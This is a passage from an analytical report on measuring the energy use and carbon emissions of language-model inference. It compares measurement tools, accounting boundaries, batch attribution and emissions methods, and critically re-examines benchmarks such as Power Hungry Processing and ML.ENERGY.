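Fischer found that CodeCarbon's totals were consistently 20–30% below the meter's. In five tests of training runs in *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023), CodeCarbon reported between 80% and 102% of the wattmeter's value, closer than the other tools tested. On the H100 server of Kocher and colleagues, its total was only 10.3% too low, partly by luck. CodeCarbon estimated memory power at 3 watts per 8 gigabytes, or 750 watts for the server's 2,000 gigabytes, while the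 memory actually drew 12 watts. This overestimate made up for much of the power used by fans and other parts that CodeCarbon does not measure.

An error of 20–30% that affects both models equally does not change the ratio between them. If it affected only one, it could easily produce or hide a 1.2-fold gap, but not a tenfold one. But when Fischer ran the image classifiers on the CPU alone, the error in joules was nearly always more than ten times as large as on the GPU. Slower runs probably explain part of this, since a constant error in power adds up over time. Figures for small models on CPUs are therefore less certain than those for models on GPUs.

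*Zeus*, a library from the group behind the measurements by Chung and colleagues, is narrower in scope. It reports the energy used while a marked section of code runs, using the GPU's running total of energy use where the card has one. Its GPU figures are only as accurate as NVIDIA's sensor.

### Meters at the wall

A meter between the server and the socket measures all the electricity the server uses, including what its fans use and what is lost in the power supply. Such meters are very accurate but expensive and hard to install widely, and they cannot measure the electricity used by a single service, according to *An experimental comparison of software-based power meters*.

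MLPerf Power sets rules for measuring the energy that machine-learning systems use. Participants in its inference tests for larger machines connect the whole system to an approved power analyser and synchronise the analyser's clock with the system's. They measure only while the model is working, and they repeat any task that takes less than 60 seconds until 60 seconds have passed. The result is in samples per joule, the inverse of energy per request. Tschand and colleagues report 1,841 measurements from 60 systems, ranging from microcontrollers to data-centre machines.

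Many servers have an alternative, a management chip that reports the whole machine's power through an interface called IPMI. It works well only if nobody else is using the server. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) found that IPMI on a shared machine overstated one training job's energy use by a factor of about 11, because the reading included other people's work.

### Models on other companies' servers

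Customers of a commercial chatbot can't use any of these instruments, so they have to estimate. *EcoLogits*, one tool for doing this, bases its estimates on the model's size and the number of output tokens. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared EcoLogits estimates with CodeCarbon readings for 31 test runs of models that could be measured directly. The median reading was 0.9 times the estimate. If CodeCarbon's readings were as far below the wall meter's as in Fischer's tests, the true figure would have been somewhat above the estimate.

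EcoLogits ignores the length of the input, as Pathania, Mehra and colleagues (2026) point out in *SEALing the Gap*. For a review with 150 tokens of instructions and a one-word answer, this leaves out most of the computation and so favours the general-purpose model. Their tool, SEAL, estimates prefill and decode separately, from features such as model size, response time and a guess at the type of GPU. They checked it on two Llama 2 models with a short prompt and 64 output tokens. It estimated 426 and 707 joules, where another group had measured 350 and 602, so its estimates were 22% and 17% too high. (The paper reports 19.5% and 16.0% because it divides by the average of the estimate and the measurement.) In cross-validation for models larger than those in its training data, as many commercial models are, the mean error was 25% for prefill and 32% for decode.

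### Which equipment counts

The choice of system boundary can change the result by more than the error of most instruments. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, on a server with two GPUs and recorded the power of each component. In one test, ordinary chat requests arrived at four per second, and the GPUs drew 792 watts while the whole server drew 1,327 watts. If the server kept up with the requests, each one used 198 joules on the GPUs and 332 joules across the whole server. Output per request was about the same as at two requests per second, which suggests that the server did keep up.

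The next two steps need assumptions. Suppose the operator keeps one idle spare server, drawing 600 watts, for every five busy ones, and the data centre has the average overhead of 1.52:

| What counts | Calculation | Energy per request (J) |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs only | 792 W ÷ 4 requests per second | 198 |
| Whole server | 1,327 W ÷ 4 | 332 |
| Plus a share of the idle spare | (1,327 W + 120 W) ÷ 4 | 362 |
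| Plus cooling and power conversion | 362 J × 1.52 | 550 |

The same request uses 198 joules if only GPU electricity is counted, or 550 joules if the rest of the data centre's electricity is included. Comparing a GPU-only figure for one model with a full data-centre figure for another, such as the one Google publishes for its own service, would therefore introduce a nearly threefold difference unrelated to the models.

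No universal factor converts one boundary into another. GPU readings missed 41–45% of the server's energy across the three kinds of work that Luo and colleagues tested. That range is narrow, but they tested one model on one server and did not check the server's sensors with an outside meter. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) used simple regression to predict a whole server's energy from NVML readings, with an average error between 28.5% and 44.2%, depending on the model.

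Measuring only the GPU's electricity use usually favours the small model. If that model runs on a CPU, almost none of its energy is counted. If it runs on a mostly idle GPU, the rest of the server uses a larger share of the total energy than it does for a large model that keeps the GPU busy.

Counting the whole server can overstate the energy a job uses. In *Minibatch persistency, eight years later*, one training job used 54.5 kilojoules on its GPU while the server used 210.9, mainly because seven other GPUs drew power while idle. The job raised the server's power draw by 349 watts over its idle level and the GPU's by 270. If a small model needs only one GPU of eight, its energy total should arguably include the idle seven only if nobody else could have used them.

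Whether to include cooling depends on the purpose. MLPerf Power leaves out PUE, which describes the building, because an efficient building could make an inefficient computer look better. A shop that wants to know its total electricity use needs to include cooling.

### Dividing a shared batch

When a server works on 20 requests at once, the meter measures only their combined electricity use. Benchmarks usually divide the total by the number of requests, which is reasonable if the requests are alike. But on a chatbot's server, a one-word classification may share a batch with a long essay. Dividing by tokens seems fairer, but it assumes that energy use is proportional to the number of tokens.

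*JouleShare* (2026) compares dividing a batch's energy by tokens with the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint cost. If requests joined the batch one at a time, each would add some energy, depending on which requests were already there. A request's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over all possible orders. The JouleShare software calculates this by running every subset of a small group of requests and measuring the GPU's energy each time. Across 16 combinations of model and workload, dividing by tokens assigned about a quarter of the energy to the wrong requests.

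Running every subset is impractical for larger batches, since 20 requests have more than a million subsets. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) offers a shortcut. A server processes a batch in steps, and each step uses some energy that does not depend on which requests are in it, such as the energy to read the weights. If that shared energy is $a$ joules per step and $m_k$ requests take part in step $k$, the charge for request $i$ is

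$$\text{energy}_i = e_i + \sum_{k} \frac{a}{m_k}$$

where $e_i$ is the energy of the request's own work and the sum covers the steps it takes part in. The formula assumes that the steps stay the same when a request is missing. On real servers they shift, so the paper adds a correction by simulating the schedule.

Suppose each step uses 10 joules of shared energy plus 1 joule for each request in it. A classification that needs one step and a short text that needs five start at the same time, and together they use 56 joules. An equal split assigns 28 joules to each request. A split by output tokens, at one token per step, assigns 9.3 joules to the classification. The classification's Shapley value is 6 joules, which is its own joule plus half the shared energy of the one step it takes part in. The text's Shapley value is the remaining 50 joules.

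Using a chatbot's average energy per request as the energy use of a classification is the same as splitting the total equally between requests. Here, that overstates the classification's energy use almost fivefold, which makes general-purpose models look worse on short tasks than they are. If the text is being generated anyway, the classification adds only 1 joule. That is the right figure for the effect of one extra review, but counting every request this way would leave 10 of the 56 joules unassigned.

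### Per token, per request or per correct answer

Longer answers can use less energy per token but more per request, so a model that writes needlessly long answers can look efficient when measured per token. Vellaisamy and colleagues ran Llama-3.2-1B on an H200 GPU with a batch of 16 long prompts. When they increased the answers from 10 to 512 tokens, the energy per output token fell from 7.46 to 0.72 joules, because the energy used to process the prompt was spread over more tokens. The energy per request rose from about 74 to 371 joules.

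Neither unit takes account of whether the answer is right. Dividing the energy by the number of correct answers does, and it can reverse a ranking when the two models use similar amounts of energy, as in this invented example:

| | Fine-tuned model | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per request | 10 J | 12 J |
| Output tokens per request (a label counts as one) | 1 | 30 |
| Correct answers | 60% | 90% |
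| Energy per output token | 10 J | 0.4 J |
| Energy per correct answer | 16.7 J | 13.3 J |

The fine-tuned model ranks better per request and worse on the other two measures. Accuracy can reverse a ranking only if the ratio between the models' accuracies is larger than the ratio between their energy use. A model that gets 90% right but uses ten times the energy of one that gets 60% right still uses more energy per correct answer. Energy per correct answer also counts only the electricity wasted on a wrong answer, although the shop may lose a customer if a complaint is wrongly sorted.

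### Average and marginal emissions

The International Energy Agency publishes carbon intensities averaged over all the power stations in a region, and CodeCarbon also uses averages. Kocher and colleagues, for example, applied 381 grams per kilowatt-hour for a German mix with 43% fossil fuels. An average gives each request a proportional share of the grid's emissions.

*Marginal* intensity measures how much emissions change when demand rises or falls slightly. In a region that runs mostly on hydropower, the average might be 30 grams per kilowatt-hour, but if a gas-fired station covers any additional demand, the marginal figure could be 400. The marginal figure is more relevant if the shop is deciding whether to switch models. No meter can identify which power station responded to a request, so marginal figures come from models of the grid. They also depend on the time horizon, because lasting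 growth in demand can lead to new power stations, which may or may not be clean.

The choice between average and marginal figures does not affect a comparison of two models on the same grid at the same time. On different grids, the model that uses less electricity can even cause more emissions. Take the 550-joule request from the table, which is 0.153 Wh with cooling included, and suppose a small model does the same job with a third of that, 0.051 Wh. The large model runs in the European Union, where the average is 170 grams per kilowatt-hour, and the small one in India, where it is 695:

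- large model: 0.153 Wh × 0.170 g per Wh = 0.026 g
- small model: 0.051 Wh × 0.695 g per Wh = 0.035 g

The small model emits about 36% more. It would emit less than the large model only if it used less than about a quarter of the large model's electricity. Moving the small model to the European Union would cut its emissions to 0.009 grams, so its higher emissions are not a reason to choose the large model if the shop can choose where to run the small one.

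### Location-based and market-based accounting

These figures are *location-based* because they use the carbon intensity of the grid that supplies the data centre. Companies also report *market-based* emissions, which reflect the electricity they have contracted to buy. An operator that buys enough renewable energy certificates can report zero emissions from its electricity, even if gas and coal generate most of the local grid's electricity at night.

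If the company that runs the large model in the example buys certificates for all its electricity and the shop buys none, the large model's market-based emissions are zero. No small model could have a lower figure, however little electricity it used. The certificates reduce actual emissions only if buying them leads to additional clean generation. Market-based figures are a poor basis for comparing models because they depend on a company's electricity contracts as well as on how much electricity its computers use.

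### Emissions from making the hardware

Embodied emissions occur before the first request, so the calculation spreads them over the server's working life. The Green Software Foundation's method multiplies the total by the share of the hardware's expected life reserved for the software, and by the share of the hardware's resources reserved for it. Dividing the result by the number of requests in that time gives the embodied emissions per request.

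Suppose making a server causes 3,000 kilograms of emissions and the server lasts five years. At a constant four requests per second, it handles about 631 million requests, so manufacturing adds 0.005 grams of emissions per request. This is about 7% of the 0.066 grams from the 550-joule request's electricity at the world average carbon intensity. In the European Union the figure would be 18%, because the electricity is cleaner while manufacturing emissions stay the same.

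If the same server handles only one request a minute, each request's share of the embodied emissions rises to 1.1 grams, 240 times as much, and electricity per request rises too. A small model on its own nearly idle server can therefore have higher embodied emissions per request than a large model on a busy one. A small model that uses a fraction of a machine the shop already owns has a much smaller share. Assuming the server is replaced after three years instead of five raises the figure by two thirds.

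### Standards and disclosure rules

The Green Software Foundation's specification, which is also an international standard (ISO/IEC 21031), combines these steps:

$$\text{SCI} = \frac{E \times I + M}{R}$$

$E$ is the electricity the software uses, $I$ the carbon intensity of the grid, $M$ the embodied share and $R$ the number of functional units, such as requests. Companies must use the local grid's carbon intensity and may not lower the score with offsets or renewable energy certificates. The foundation's extension for AI has separate scores for developing a model and for using it, which includes inference. Both documents are voluntary. Two companies can follow the method and still publish figures that readers can't compare, if one reports per token and the other per request.

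The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used set of rules for corporate emissions, covers a company's electricity use over a whole year. Since 2015 its rules have called for companies in markets with energy certificates to report both a location-based and a market-based total. A consultation on stricter rules opened in October 2025. Under the proposal, certificates would have to come from the same hour as the consumption and from a grid that could deliver the electricity, which would make it harder to claim solar power for requests answered at night. Neither the existing rules nor the proposal requires a figure per request or per model.

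The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. If they do not know it, they may base the figure on the computing resources used. The Act does not require a figure per request. On a form in the EU's voluntary code of practice, providers report the energy used in training, but for inference they report only the number of operations on a benchmark task. Providers give this documentation to the authorities when asked and do not have to publish it, and most developers of freely licensed open models are exempt. The duty does not apply to a small classifier that only sorts reviews, so even with full access to the documentation, the shop would have figures for only one of its two options.

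## Tests that run one request at a time

The simplest way to compare models is to send each one the same requests, one after another, and divide the total energy by the number of requests. Luccioni and colleagues did this in *Power Hungry Processing*, the source of the claim that general-purpose models use more energy than fine-tuned models even at equal size. Among the models the paper compares numerically, the most similar differ in energy use by a factor of about 3.4. The larger gaps it reports involve much larger general-purpose models or the extremes of a range.

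### How the study worked

The team tested 88 models on ten tasks, six with only text and four with images. For each task, they chose three of the most downloaded datasets on Hugging Face and eight of the most downloaded models made for that task, which gave 30 datasets and 80 models. The other eight models were general-purpose. Each model processed 1,000 requests from every dataset it was tested on, and the team repeated each run ten times. Runs of 1,000 requests avoid most of the sensor errors that affect a single short request.

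All the models ran on a rented Amazon server in Oregon with eight A100 GPUs. Only one GPU worked at a time, on a single request. CodeCarbon recorded the energy used by the processor, the memory and all eight GPUs, including the seven that were idle.

The task-specific models produced these averages for the text tasks:

| Task | What the model does | Energy per 1,000 requests (kWh) | Energy per request (J) |
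|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | labels a text | 0.002 | 7 |
| Extractive question answering | marks the answer in a given passage | 0.003 | 11 |
| Masked language modelling | fills in a hidden word | 0.003 | 11 |
| Token classification | labels each word | 0.004 | 14 |
| Text generation | continues a text by ten tokens | 0.047 | 169 |
| Summarisation | writes a short summary | 0.049 | 176 |

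Tasks that need only one pass through the network used 2 to 4 watt-hours per 1,000 requests, while tasks that involve writing used nearly 50. Summarisation took about 25 times as much energy as text classification, even though specialised models did both. Image generation averaged 2,900 watt-hours per 1,000 requests, more than 1,450 times as much as text classification.

### The eight general-purpose models

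The general-purpose models came from two families. Google's Flan-T5 models are *sequence-to-sequence* models, in which an encoder processes the input and a separate decoder generates the answer. The BLOOMz models have only a decoder. BigScience, an international research collaboration, made them by fine-tuning its BLOOM models to follow instructions.

The team gave these models three of the ten tasks: text classification, extractive question answering and summarisation. They used the same texts as for the fine-tuned models and kept the instructions the same for every general-purpose model. The averages over the three tasks were:

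| Model | Type | Parameters | Energy per 1,000 requests (kWh) | Emissions per 1,000 requests (g CO2-equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-base | sequence-to-sequence | 222 million | 0.026 | 3.67 |
| Flan-T5-large | sequence-to-sequence | 750 million | 0.055 | 7.68 |
| Flan-T5-xl | sequence-to-sequence | 2.8 billion | 0.058 | 8.08 |
| Flan-T5-xxl | sequence-to-sequence | 11 billion | 0.083 | 11.48 |
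| BLOOMz-560M | decoder | 559 million | 0.054 | 7.50 |
| BLOOMz-1B | decoder | 1.7 billion | 0.062 | 8.66 |
| BLOOMz-3B | decoder | 3 billion | 0.073 | 10.17 |
| BLOOMz-7B | decoder | 7 billion | 0.104 | 14.46 |

The 0.054 kWh for BLOOMz-560M is 27 times the 0.002 kWh for the average fine-tuned classifier, but only the BLOOMz-560M figure includes summarisation, so the ratio doesn't compare the models on the same tasks. BLOOMz-560M emitted only 2.34 grams per 1,000 requests on question answering. If its 7.5-gram average gives the three tasks equal weight, the other two add up to about 20 grams, probably nearly all from summarisation.

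The table also compares general-purpose models of similar size. BLOOMz-3B emitted 26% more than Flan-T5-xl, and BLOOMz-7B emitted more than the larger Flan-T5-xxl. Luccioni and colleagues attribute this to attention, because a decoder-only model such as BLOOMz reads stored results for the whole text in every layer as it generates output. Another likely reason is that a sequence-to-sequence model such as Flan-T5 uses only some of its parameters for each token, because input tokens pass through the encoder and output tokens through the decoder. On question answering, where answers are short, the smallest models of the two families emitted almost the same amount.

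### Three different carbon intensities

The emissions in the table don't match the carbon intensity in the paper's text, which is 297.6 grams per kilowatt-hour for the Oregon data centre. Dividing each row's emissions by its energy gives between 138 and 141 grams per kilowatt-hour. The study's totals, 178.97 kilograms and 754.66 kilowatt-hours, imply a third figure of 237 grams per kilowatt-hour.

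According to its documentation, CodeCarbon uses cruder values for both energy and carbon intensity when it lacks better data. This could account for the mismatch, but the paper contains no explanation for it.

The mismatch would distort the comparison if the carbon intensity differed between the fine-tuned and general-purpose models, but it appears to be the same for both in the published figures. The most demanding image generator used 11.49 kWh and emitted 1,594 grams, which again gives 139 grams per kilowatt-hour. The fine-tuned summarisation models averaged 0.049 kWh, which at that intensity would emit 6.8 grams, within the paper's reported range of 4 to 10 grams. At 297.6 grams per kilowatt-hour, they would emit 14.6 grams, which is above that range.

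The ratios between models are therefore probably sound, but every figure in grams would roughly double at the carbon intensity given in the text. The conversions to joules below use an intensity of 139 grams.

### The closest match in size

On question answering, a fine-tuned version of BERT-large emitted 0.70 grams per 1,000 requests. Flan-T5-base emitted 2.36 grams, 3.4 times as much, and BLOOMz-560M emitted 2.34 grams, 3.3 times as much. In energy, this is about 18 joules per question for BERT-large and 61 for each of the other two. (The paper describes the difference as "less than 3 times", which its own numbers contradict.)

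BERT-large has about 340 million parameters, so neither match is exact. Flan-T5-base has about a third fewer parameters and still used more energy. BLOOMz-560M has 1.6 times as many, but it is a closer match than this ratio implies, because its layers do almost the same arithmetic for each token as BERT-large's. Both models have 24 layers with a hidden dimension of 1,024. According to BigScience's *Model Card for Bloom-560m* (2022), 257 million of the underlying model's parameters are in the table of token vectors, which leaves 302 million for the layers. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the whole family, confirms that the BLOOMz versions keep the same design.

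Some models answered more accurately than others. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, BERT-large scored 0.93 out of 1 for overlap with the correct answers, Flan-T5-base 0.95 and BLOOMz-560M 0.43. On questions from the second version of SQuAD, BERT-large scored 0.84 and Flan-T5-base 0.48.

### Where the larger ratios come from

The abstract describes general-purpose models as "orders of magnitude more expensive", even after controlling for parameter count. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The larger ratios in the paper's text come from less similar models:

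| Task | Fine-tuned model (g) | General-purpose model (g) | Ratio of emissions | Ratio of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | BERT-large, 0.70 | Flan-T5-base, 2.36 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| Question answering | BERT-large, 0.70 | BLOOMz-560M, 2.34 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Text classification | NLP Town's review classifier, 0.32 | Flan-T5-xl, 2.66 | 8.3 | about 17 |
| Text classification | NLP Town's review classifier, 0.32 | BLOOMz-7B, 4.67 | 14.6 | about 42 |
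| Science questions (SciQ) | most efficient models, 0.3 | general-purpose models, 10 | 33 | not given |

The ratio of 33 for SciQ compares the most efficient fine-tuned models with general-purpose models that the paper doesn't name. These cannot be the smallest ones, Flan-T5-base and BLOOMz-560M, which averaged less than 2.4 grams over three question-answering datasets. Neither could have reached 10 grams on SciQ, even if it had emitted nothing on the other two.

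Summarisation is a useful check because the fine-tuned models also have to generate text. They emitted 4 to 10 grams per 1,000 requests, while the general-purpose models emitted 20 to 30, or 2 to 7.5 times as much. Luccioni and colleagues attribute most of this difference to size, since no fine-tuned summarisation model had more than 600 million parameters and the largest general-purpose model had 11 billion. Longer outputs widen the gap between the two groups when only the general-purpose model has to generate text. Luccioni and colleagues make the claim about longer outputs without this condition, but the summaries were the longest outputs in the study, and the paper describes the gap for summarisation as less marked.

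The summaries in the test were also only about 9 to 14 tokens long. The inputs from a collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles averaged 54 tokens, far fewer than a full article, so the team probably shortened them. Summarising a whole article would take more energy with either kind of model.

The study's choice of models makes it impossible to isolate the effect of being general-purpose. Hugging Face's interactive demo of the study repeats the claim for "models with a similar number of parameters" and sorts the models into task-specific encoders, task-specific sequence-to-sequence models, general-purpose sequence-to-sequence models and general-purpose decoders. It has no group of task-specific decoders. For classification and question answering, every fine-tuned model is an encoder that outputs labels or marks a passage, while every general-purpose model writes text, so a difference between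 the groups could come from either property.

A fairer test would compare BLOOMz-560M with a copy of itself fine-tuned for one task. The study did not include such a pair, though Hugging Face hosts a fine-tuned copy with the same 24 layers and a classification head instead of the step that generates text.

### Does choosing from a whole vocabulary explain the gap?

Luccioni and colleagues attribute the gap in classification to the number of options each model scores. A fine-tuned sentiment classifier chooses between two labels, while a general-purpose model has to generate the word "positive" or "negative", so it scores every token in its list, or *vocabulary*. BLOOMz is a good test of this because its vocabulary has about 250,000 entries, covering 45 human languages and 12 programming languages.

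The parameter counts for BLOOMz-560M allow a direct calculation at the usual two operations per parameter:

$$\text{layers: } 2 \times 302{,}313{,}472 \approx 0.605 \text{ billion operations per token}$$

$$\text{vocabulary: } 2 \times 250{,}880 \times 1{,}024 \approx 0.514 \text{ billion operations per scoring}$$

The vocabulary count includes 200 unused entries that pad the list to a convenient length. Scoring is expensive compared with processing one token, but the model needs to do it only at the last input token to produce a one-token answer. Some software computes scores at every input position anyway and throws away all but the last. The study's average input lengths for its three classification datasets give these results:

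| Dataset | Input tokens | Layers (billions of operations) | Vocabulary scored once | Vocabulary scored at every position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST 2 (film-review sentences) | 28 | 17.1 | +0.5 (3.0%) | +14.6 (85%) |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film-review sentences) | 30 | 18.2 | +0.5 (2.8%) | +15.5 (85%) |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 59 | 35.5 | +0.5 (1.4%) | +30.2 (85%) |

Scoring the vocabulary once adds at most 3% to the arithmetic. If the software scored it at every position, the arithmetic would nearly double, which is still well short of a 3.4-fold gap. A change in the software could also remove that unnecessary work.

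Memory traffic gives the explanation somewhat more support, because the GPU has to read the whole vocabulary table each time it scores the vocabulary, and the table is 85% as large as all the layers together. But given the energy the H100 uses to move data, each reading takes only about 0.05 joules at 16 bits per weight, or 0.1 joules at 32 bits. BLOOMz-560M used about 61 joules per question, so even several readings would account for well under 1% of the total.

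### Passes, layers and waiting time

Reading all the layer weights takes about as little energy as reading the vocabulary table, so most of the 61 joules must come from something else. The likely source is the power the server drew throughout the request, whether or not the hardware was doing useful work.

The energy use of the larger BLOOMz models supports this. BLOOMz-3B has more than five times as many parameters as BLOOMz-560M but used only 35% more energy. According to *BLOOM*, the smaller model has 24 layers and the larger one has 30, or 25% more. BLOOMz-1B has the same number of layers as BLOOMz-560M and three times as many parameters, and used 15% more energy. Layers run one after another, and each gives the GPU little to do when it handles a single short request, so the number of layers can affect the running time more than their width. Width matters more in the largest models. BLOOMz-7B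 has the same 30 layers as BLOOMz-3B but used 42% more energy.

Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues (2026) report in *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* that Argerich and Patiño-Martínez found a similar effect in the Pythia models. The 1-billion-parameter model, which has 16 layers, used less energy per token than the 410-million-parameter model, which has 24.

If time determines most of the energy, the number of passes through the layers should roughly predict the gap. BERT-large makes one pass per question. BLOOMz-560M wrote an average of 1.85 tokens per answer over the three question-answering datasets. This count probably leaves out the token that ends each answer, since the average on SST 2 was 0.98 and the model should generate at least one token per answer. With the end token included, BLOOMz-560M made about 2.85 passes per answer through 24 layers of the same dimensions as BERT-large's.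 The measured ratio was 3.3, so the extra passes could explain most of the gap.

The same calculation works less well for Flan-T5-base. It has 12 encoder layers, which run once, and 12 decoder layers, which run about 3.1 times, counting the end token. This makes 49 layer runs, about twice BERT-large's 24, but the measured ratio was 3.4. Flan-T5-base's decoder layers have an extra attention step, and the software that controls text generation also takes time.

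The server used a good deal of power regardless of the model. A reader asked on the web page for the paper by Luccioni and colleagues whether the results included the seven idle GPUs and 1,148 gigabytes of mostly unused memory. According to the paper, they included the GPUs. If CodeCarbon also counted all the memory at its usual 3 watts per 8 gigabytes, that would add 430 watts. Assuming 50 watts for each idle GPU, the total is 780 watts before counting the working GPU and the processor. If the whole server drew about 1,000 watts, 18 joules would correspond to 18 milliseconds and 61 joules to 61 milliseconds.

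Power of this kind inflates the energy figures for every model and pushes the ratio between two models' figures towards the ratio of their running times. A large model that makes the GPU work harder then looks less demanding relative to a small one than it would if only the working GPU's energy were counted. This may partly explain why Flan-T5-xxl used only 3.2 times as much energy as Flan-T5-base, although it has 50 times as many parameters.

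### The dispute over a batch of one

Luccioni and colleagues ran one request at a time because requests in real use vary so much that they can be hard to group. They also write that their study does not represent all deployments. The ML.ENERGY group, which includes Chung and colleagues, objects that a batch of one leaves the GPU mostly underused and so inflates the energy per request.

The objection is strong for popular services, which receive enough requests to fill large batches. These include web search and navigation, the paper's main examples of unnecessary use of general-purpose models. Batching would probably lower both figures and narrow the gap between them, because it saves the most energy in models that generate text. The 3.4-fold ratio is therefore weak evidence about a search engine.

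A shop that classifies a few reviews an hour can rarely form a batch, so testing with a batch of one is realistic. But the test sent each request as soon as the previous one finished, while a real server with little traffic waits between requests. If a server draws 100 watts while waiting and receives one review a minute, the waiting uses about 6,000 joules per review. The difference between 18 and 61 joules is less than 1% of that. The shop would save far more by switching the server off between reviews or running the classifier on a machine that is on anyway.

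The paper cites an earlier measurement of the full BLOOM model, which has 176 billion parameters, running as a live online service. The model used about 0.004 kWh (14,400 joules) per request, 40 times as much as BLOOMz-7B, although it is only 25 times as large. The larger gap in energy use reflects the live deployment, since the BLOOMz models ran in a laboratory test without pauses.

### The AI Energy Score

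Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) write in *Misinformation by Omission* that transparency about AI models' resource demands has decreased as the models have grown, leaving users with little or no information. Hugging Face, Salesforce and other partners launched the AI Energy Score in February 2025 to provide energy figures for individual models. Like the 2023 study, it measures the energy used for 1,000 requests on a given task. It then rates each model from one to five stars relative to other models on that task. The stars help users choose between two summarisation models but do not show how much energy summarisation takes compared with classification.

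### Local models on a gaming GPU

In August 2026, Zähl and colleagues published a test of 18 general-purpose models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on an NVIDIA RTX 4060 Ti, a graphics card for home computers. The models ran in Ollama, a program for using language models locally, which by default stores each weight in about 4 to 8 bits instead of 16. Each model answered 15 prompts three times. The prompts ranged from "What is the capital of France?" to a request to explain how language models work. The team read the graphics card's power twice a second and did not measure the rest of the computer.

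Qwen3.5 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, used 3,590 joules per prompt with reasoning switched on. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, used 98.6 joules. The larger model used 36 times as much energy because it generated roughly five times as many tokens and used about seven times as much energy for each one, close to the eightfold difference in size.

The team tested five models with reasoning both on and off, which isolates the effect of reasoning in an unchanged model:

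| Model | Reasoning off (J per prompt) | Reasoning on (J per prompt) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 319 | 2,244 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 879 | 3,590 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 157 | 621 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 748 | 1,839 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 539 | 908 | 1.7 |

Energy per output token rose by only 1% to 9%, so nearly all of the increase came from longer outputs. With reasoning on, the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model used more energy per prompt than any of the 7-billion-parameter models, even DeepSeek-R1 7B with reasoning on, so a small model does not guarantee low energy use if its outputs are long.

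None of the 18 models had been fine-tuned for a single task, so the test cannot show whether specialisation saves energy. It does show how much general-purpose models of similar size differ from each other. These are the lowest and highest results in four size groups, leaving out runs with reasoning on:

| Approximate size | Lowest (J per prompt) | Highest (J per prompt) | Ratio per prompt | Ratio per output token |
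|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | TinyLlama 1.1B, 110 | Gemma 3 1B, 267 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 3 billion | Llama 3.2 3B, 361 | Qwen2.5 3B, 377 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 billion | Phi-4-mini 3.8B, 277 | Qwen3.5 4B, 879 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 7 billion | DeepSeek-R1 7B, 748 | Qwen2.5 7B, 821 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Two general-purpose models of about 4 billion parameters thus differ in energy use by a factor of 3.2, almost as much as the fine-tuned and general-purpose models in the question-answering comparison. Most of this difference comes from the length of the answers, which the prompts did not specify. The team did not score the answers, so a model that used little energy may have answered concisely or left out something important.

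Absolute figures also depend strongly on the test setup. Qwen2.5 0.5B used 99 joules for an average answer of roughly 360 tokens, while BLOOMz-560M, a model of about the same size, used 61 joules for an answer of about two tokens on the eight-GPU server. The Qwen figure, from Zähl and colleagues, covers one graphics card that drew 18 watts when idle, and their software and compressed weights were also more efficient. Their readings for the shortest answers are rough, because the model can finish before the sensor has been read twice. They estimate that a user who sends 100 requests a day and gets 300-token answers would save 6.7 kWh a year, worth about two euros, by switching from the least to the most efficient model.

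## Tests on servers that handle many requests at once

Popular services run their models on servers that process many users' requests in batches, which spreads the energy for reading the model's weights over all the requests in a batch. The ML.ENERGY group at the University of Michigan measures energy use under these conditions. In January 2026, Chung and colleagues published results for 46 models that generate text, images or video. They tested seven tasks and 1,858 configurations, varying the batch size, the type of GPU (NVIDIA's H100 or the newer B200) and the number of GPUs. Their figures cover only GPU electricity.

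The study shows how much energy a general-purpose model uses on a busy server, and a fine-tuned model would have to use less than that to save energy. The study cannot establish whether fine-tuning does so, because it includes no encoders or small classifiers.

### Measuring a server in its steady state

The method comes from Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*. They send all the test requests at once to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The program works on as many requests as its batch limit allows and starts a new one whenever another finishes. The batch is smaller at the start, while it fills up, and at the end, when the queue runs out. In between it stays at its limit, and the group calls this period the steady state. Only the energy and tokens from this period count:

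$$\text{energy per request} = \frac{\text{energy in the steady state}}{\text{output tokens in the steady state}} \times \text{average output tokens per request}$$

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 32B used 0.151 joules per output token in conversation on one B200 GPU. Its answers averaged 627 tokens, so the average answer used about 95 joules.

These figures are for a server in its steady state, which always has requests waiting, so a service that gets few requests at night will use more energy per request than the figures suggest. The method also divides energy by output tokens, so its figures suit chat better than tasks that output one-word labels.

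### What larger batches save

Chung and colleagues found that larger batches cut energy use per token three- to fivefold, but the savings level off as the GPU approaches full use. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model nearly reached that point at a batch size of about 512, while the much larger DeepSeek R1 was still becoming more efficient at the largest batch that fit in the memory of eight B200s.

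Memory often limits the batch size. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B could handle only 64 requests at a time on one H100 GPU, but 2,048 on two. Its lowest energy per token fell by 68%, even with the second GPU's power included. Response time is the other limit, because each token takes longer in a large batch. In the 2025 benchmark, Chung and colleagues allowed Llama 3.1 8B up to 100 milliseconds per token, which is still faster than most people read, and this cut the energy per answer by 44% compared with the fastest setting. A shop using a model to sort reviews could accept a much longer delay.

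With batching, a larger model can use less energy than a smaller one. On an A100, Microsoft's 7-billion-parameter Phi-3 Small used less energy than the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 Mini once the batches were large enough. Mini stores three times as much cache, so fewer requests fit in memory.

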